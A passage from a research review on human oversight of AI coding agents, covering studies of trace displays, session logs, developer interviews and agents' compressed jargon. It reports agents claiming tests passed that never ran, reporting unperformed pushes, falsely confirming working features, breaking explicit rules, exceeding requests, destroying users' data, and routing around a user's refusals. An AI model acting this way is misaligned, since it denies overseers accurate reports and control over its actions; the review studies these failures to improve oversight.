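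These results are tentative because the study had so few participants. There were only 11 missed errors with each display. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, which barely excludes zero, and the interval for faster error finding includes zero. The study also can't rule out a real change in the rate of correct rejection. With 24 wrong answers per display, the difference has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, or more if people's answers to different questions are related. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the effect of the display.

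### Reading and redirecting a coding agent's work

A display can avoid some false ticks by using the action log instead of the agent's description of its work. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this with VibeTrace, a tool for following and redirecting a coding agent. They had interviewed 12 experienced users of such agents, who doubted the agents' summaries of their own work and wanted to see what the agents had actually done.

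VibeTrace draws each part of a job as a chain of symbols for actions such as reading a file, changing code or running a command. A larger symbol means the action took longer, a more opaque one means it used more of the model's computation, and a red one means it failed. A user can select any earlier action and send the agent down a different path from there, keeping the work that came before. The abandoned path stays on the screen so the user can compare the two.

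In an experiment, 20 people who had used coding agents answered questions about how an agent had worked and where it had gone wrong. They were right 95% of the time with VibeTrace and 76% of the time with the ordinary log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the log.

These are the largest gains in this group of studies, but the red symbols make one kind of error, failed commands, unusually easy to find. The software can detect a command that fails, but not one that runs successfully on a bad assumption, as when the web agent guessed the price of a child's ticket.

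The experiment tested people's reading of the traces, not their ability to steer an agent. Yan and colleagues tested the benefits of steering in a separate experiment without people. Whenever an agent's fix for a software bug failed the official tests, a program sent the agent back with a fixed message to look for the cause more carefully. The system then turned lessons from these corrections into written advice for later tasks. On 20 new tasks, each run five times, the agent succeeded in 68 of 100 runs with this advice and 65 of 100 without it. The feedback depended on test results that an operator wouldn't always have.

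### Understanding the finished program

An operator may also need to understand an agent's finished work, for instance to fix it when the agent isn't available. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

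The researchers then gave the students a surprise test on their own programs. Without seeing the full code, the students answered 12 questions, such as which functions it contained and how the page would change if a certain line were different. They then had 20 minutes to add new features, such as a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this part.

Students with the agent completed the first task faster and more accurately than students with the chatbot, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding their programs. If scores follow a bell curve, about four out of five chatbot users understood their code better than the average agent user.

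The two groups did about equally well at adding features. The agent users started with better programs, which made the job easier, but they knew less about those programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

Comprehension also varied with how students used the agent. Nearly all of them copied the task's requirements into it at some point, and these students averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. The nine who translated requirements into programming terms averaged 74%. Students who approved changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending the next request. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so their reviewing habits may not have caused the difference. They still understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

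Some of the questions tested memory for details, which people naturally remember better when they write the code themselves and which an operator can often look up. But students who used the agent also did worse on questions about the purpose of parts of their code. The agent had explained its edits and shown every change for approval, but like the people who accepted the web agent's answers, many students apparently saw little need to read the explanations and changes once the result looked right. Students still preferred the agent, even though they recognized that they understood less with it.

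Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes in such a small program, giving students even less reason to look at the code.

### Why the results differ

How well people catch errors in a model's reasoning depends largely on whether they can check a step without relying on the model. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people make better decisions only when they make the answer easier to verify. Suppose the drone operator reads in a trace, "The mast can swing 6 metres and the drone needs 2 metres of clearance, so it should stay 9 metres away." She can see that the sum is wrong. If the trace gives the correct total of 8 metres but the mast can really swing 9 metres, she can't detect the error from the screen alone.

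The students checking school mathematics had all the information they needed, and a clearer layout made it easier to compare. The web agent's users often needed a fact from a page the agent hadn't opened. Links to the agent's own evidence can't supply that fact, and a neat set of links can make the search look more complete than it was.

Planted errors are also easier to find than many natural ones. Researchers usually insert an error at one point in sound reasoning, where it can visibly contradict the surrounding steps. When a model makes its own mistake, it writes the rest of the trace to be consistent with it. The guessed ticket price, for example, led to a consistent calculation of the family's savings. Researchers also created the gaps in the moral reasoning, but removing those steps left no contradiction, and people mostly overlooked the gaps.

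The difficulty of the task limits what any display can achieve. If readers can solve the problem in their heads, as with the clips, they will judge the answer correctly even with a bad display. If they lack the knowledge to check it, a good display may only make them more comfortable with the model's answer. School mathematics suits these experiments because undergraduates can do it but make mistakes when keeping track of several numbers.

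Finally, participants knew that their job was to check, and errors were common. Nine out of ten solutions were wrong in the mathematics experiment, and half of the answers were wrong in the last web-agent study. In that study, people with the new display spent an average of 221 seconds on each answer. An operator who spent that long on each of 100 answers would need about six hours. If five were wrong and she caught errors at the same rate, she would find two or three.

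## Records of how people supervise AI agents at work

Developers often give a coding agent a task, do something else, and come back to a message describing what the agent did. Some developers publish complete records of these sessions, and researchers have analysed thousands of them. Other researchers have asked developers what they read and what they let agents do.

### What a final report leaves out

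A session can leave three records: the agent's stated plan, the action log, and the agent's final report to the developer. In an invented example, a developer asks the agent to fix a bug in how a program handles dates.

| Record | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated plan** | The agent writes it | Read the code, fix it, run the tests |
| **Action log** | The surrounding software records it | Seven files read, then three edits |
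| **Final report** | The agent writes it | "Fixed the date bug. All tests pass." |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these records in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, about 83% of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. Their main measure is

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to / all logged actions)

In the example, the claim about the bug matches one of the edits, but the claim about the tests matches no action because the agent ran no tests. Omission is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Across real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

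A good summary should leave out most steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The researchers match each claim to at most one action, so even a perfect report of that length would omit 93% of the log. The measure also gives glancing at a file the same weight as deleting one. About 0.3% of the logged actions were hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders, and the omission rate for those alone would be more useful to an operator. The omission rate also doesn't show whether a report is false. The agent in the example would still have scored 0.9 if it had truthfully reported only that it fixed the bug.

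The researchers also measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. The reader was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which listed the types of action that the report implied. They scored each list by

F1 = 2 × correct entries / (entries listed + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The score mostly measures length. In a session with 59 actions, a reader who correctly inferred one action from each of four claims would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. The researchers also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken. A developer would infer such steps, such as reading a file before editing it, so she could probably reconstruct more than the model did.

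### Reports that resemble the plan

A developer who approved a plan may expect the report to match it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, then calculated what fraction of the report's sequence appears, in order, in the plan and in the log. The difference between the two fractions shows how much closer the report is to the plan. In the example, the report's sequence is "write, run". The plan contains both steps and the log contains only the first, so the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

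Reports did not generally lean towards the plan. The median lean was zero, and 39% of reports leaned towards the plan. But the lean tended to be greater when agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

Some of that correlation results from the way it is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Any part of the report that matches the plan then matches the log too, so the report can't match the plan more closely than it matches the log. It can do so only if the agent has departed from the plan. The researchers adjusted for the length of the three records, but this doesn't remove the effect. Swapping reports at random between sessions and repeating the calculation would show how much of the correlation remains.

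### The check that failed

Operators would most like to know how often a report is false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this by checking each claim against the log. They settled 45% of claims with simple rules, such as matching file names. For most of the rest, they used a language model to judge whether any logged action supported the claim.

They then checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand. The model had judged 67% of these claims supported, compared with 36% in the human coding. The two agreed on 56% of claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

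The model labelled 35% of all claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report the figure but base no conclusions on it. They regard it as a minimum because, where the model's labels differed from the human coding, they usually favoured the agent. The same model helped match claims to actions for the omission measure, where leniency would make reports look more complete than they were.

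The hand-checked claims show what can go wrong, though not how often. One agent reported that all tests passed, but the only test-related commands in its log were text searches through the test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, though its log contained no command that would have done so. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the agent might be describing something from an earlier session. But a developer who reads "All tests pass" can't tell whether the agent ran the tests or only expects them to pass.

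### When developers push back

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects for problems that developers had noticed. More than a quarter of the sessions came from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not independent.

GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded an episode of "misalignment" whenever a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of these episodes, some because the complaint came from GPT-5.4's reading and not from the developer, and others because they depended on events that the session didn't show. Experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining 16,118 episodes to be genuine.

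| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| **The agent broke an explicit rule** | 38% |
| **It misread what the developer wanted** | 27% |
| **It misreported its own progress** | 23% |
| **It wrote faulty code** | 18% |
| **It misdiagnosed a technical problem** | 12% |
| **It did more than the developer asked** | 10% |
| **It issued a malformed command** | 3% |

Some episodes have more than one label, so the shares can't be added. Misread intentions and inaccurate progress reports together account for between 27% and 50% of episodes.

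Many of the misread intentions are semantic mismatches like "hold here". One developer asked whether a page of images could be paginated. The agent agreed and built a page that loads more images as the user scrolls. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that this was unnecessary. Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of misread intentions to instructions that left out something important.

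In one case of misreported progress, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

That false report is in the data only because the developer tried the feature. If she had believed the agent, or had repaired the database herself without complaining, the method would not have recorded it. The 23% therefore includes only false reports that developers caught and complained about, and leaves out the ones they believed.

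This also makes the trends hard to interpret. The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Suppose agents make 100 false reports in each of two months, and developers catch 40 in the first and 20 in the second. The method would show false reports halving, although developers had only become less watchful. Among the episodes detected, the share involving inaccurate reports rose, but the rise was not significant when Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately.

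In about 90% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, an agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed users' data. In 91% of the cases where a session showed the problem being solved, the agent acted after the developer objected. That figure is high partly because of how episodes were defined, since an error that an agent fixes before anyone complains would rarely count as one.

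### What developers say they read

Session logs record what developers type but not what they look at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They put their effort into agreeing a plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. A few read every line, at least for important software. More often they looked for something quicker to check than the code:

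- Some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.
- Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- Many glanced over summaries, file names or explanations for anything odd.
- In an unfamiliar programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent.

The first of these habits is questionable because, in the session logs, agents on average never carried out about 28% of the types of step in their plans. Tests are a better substitute if they cover what matters and the developer sees the results herself. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. The developers also gave their agents small tasks, for which a quick look is more adequate than for a job lasting hours.

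Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners in mid-2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| **Reviews the agent's changes by hand** | 74% |
| **Checks its reasoning trace or logs** | 67% |
| **Sometimes shortens or skips reading the reasoning** | 42% |
| **Interrupts, redirects or stops the agent when necessary** | 69% |
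| **Lets it run with little monitoring** | 40% |

Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the same person may monitor one task closely and another hardly at all. About 70% said they paid more attention to important or risky work. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver software, said they tested the result and shipped it without reading anything.

Survey respondents appeared more attentive than the people interviewed earlier, but the groups and dates differ, and people who say they interrupt an agent when necessary may not be watching it. People may also overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research which found that developers did not review code labelled as AI-written in the way they said they did. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% doubted that agents always did what they claimed to do.

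### How they grant permission

Many agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. In the survey, 48% of respondents said they read these requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Participants were more cautious about riskier requests. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access.

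Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. They interpret this as fatigue, and their interviews make that plausible, but the figure doesn't establish it. If 93% of requests were harmless, a perfectly careful operator would also approve 93%. An approval log can't show how often people correctly reject requests, because it doesn't record which ones they should have refused.

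In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, including some actions that exceeded its instructions. People explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead. Rules they had written in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than approving or rejecting each action individually did, perhaps because most of the rules told the agent to ask.

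A refusal can be misunderstood too. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits he had meant to set. Codex handled each refusal as ruling out a particular command, but he may have meant to rule out that kind of action entirely. Salerno and colleagues suggest giving operators separate ways to refuse an action and to refuse an approach.

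### When the work looks finished

People may question an agent less once it has produced something that looks complete. Anthropic (2026) used a model to classify what users did in 9,830 conversations from one week on Claude.ai, its general chat service. In about 12% of them, Claude had produced an artefact such as a document, program or interactive tool.

| User behaviour | Difference when there was an artefact |
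|---|---|
| **Clarifies the goal** | +14.7 percentage points |
| **Specifies a format** | +14.5 |
| **Asks the model to explain its reasoning** | −3.1 |
| **Checks facts** | −3.7 |
| **Points out missing context** | −5.2 |

Users therefore gave more direction and expressed less doubt. Polished work may have made them less cautious, as a web agent's neatly displayed evidence seemed to do in one of the experiments on checking. But Anthropic points out that someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about the law, and that people may test a program by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show.

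Only an experiment could separate these explanations, for example by giving people the same content as a finished document or as rough notes. The same difficulty affects most comparisons in session logs. Agents broke explicit rules in 49% of the command-line episodes that Tang and colleagues found, compared with 32% of those in code editors. But developers used different agents in the two settings and gave them different work, so the interface may have had no effect. People who publish their sessions or answer surveys about agents are also probably more enthusiastic users than most.

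Logs are still the best evidence that some failures occur in ordinary work, which no laboratory task could have shown. They establish that developers ask for pagination and get endless scrolling, and that agents sometimes report running tests they didn't run.

### "Claudish"

Developers who read everything an agent writes may still struggle with its language. In 2026, users nicknamed the compressed English of Claude Code and similar agents "Claudish". The computer scientist Yuntian Deng, in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, describes it as technical terms from many fields, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", packed into very short statements about complicated relationships.

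*Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including "The prompt will lag the disk, the disk will not lie to you." This means that the information in the prompt may be out of date, and the file on the disk is more likely to be current. An operator could easily take "will not lie" to mean that the file is correct, but a current file can still contain errors.

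The evidence on how common this style is comes mostly from enthusiasts. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, reports one user's count of "load-bearing", which rose from 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 to 12 in Opus 4.7. The models often used the word even when users' instructions forbade it. Gruber (2026) describes an analysis by Louis Abraham that sorted descriptions of proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into eight styles. One style grew from 1% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by mid-2026. This may mean that agents were writing more of the descriptions while their style stayed the same.

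Nobody has established what causes Claudish. The LessWrong post suggests that it is a form of compression, since the plain versions of its examples are longer. But a plain version doesn't have to be much longer. "A green suite vouches for the paths it took" has nine words, and "Passing tests tell you only about the code they ran" has ten. Training must be involved somehow, because the habits change from one model to the next. Every, a technology publication, reports that Anthropic promised less stock phrasing in Fable 5.1 and that Every's own testers found the new model's explanations easier to follow. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show which part of training produced it. Comparing a model's style before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether Claudish is a case of language drift.

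Many developers have instead adapted to the way agents write. According to Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, regular users find it cheaper to learn the dialect than to pay for the computation an agent uses to rephrase every message. One company founder was considering testing job applicants by having them translate a paragraph of it. Deng says he now calls things "byte-identical" himself. Mint's *Now we’re all starting to talk like AI chatbots too* describes an office that keeps a tally of colleagues who say "load-bearing".

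Others use translators. Deng built one, with a dictionary, that drew over a million views on X. *claudish-to-english*, an add-on for Claude Code, has a second model rewrite each message in plain English. The second model can introduce new misunderstandings by dropping a qualification or misreading a term, so the operator may need to check the original wording, which remains available because the add-on changes only what appears on the screen.

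*Pairing with AI #2* instead describes changing how the agent writes. Its author gave Claude Code a style based on Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English devised for aircraft maintenance manuals. After a few days, he reported that the agent had stopped using strange analogies, invented jargon and several names for the same thing. Consistent names should make mismatches easier to notice, although a plainly worded report can still be wrong.
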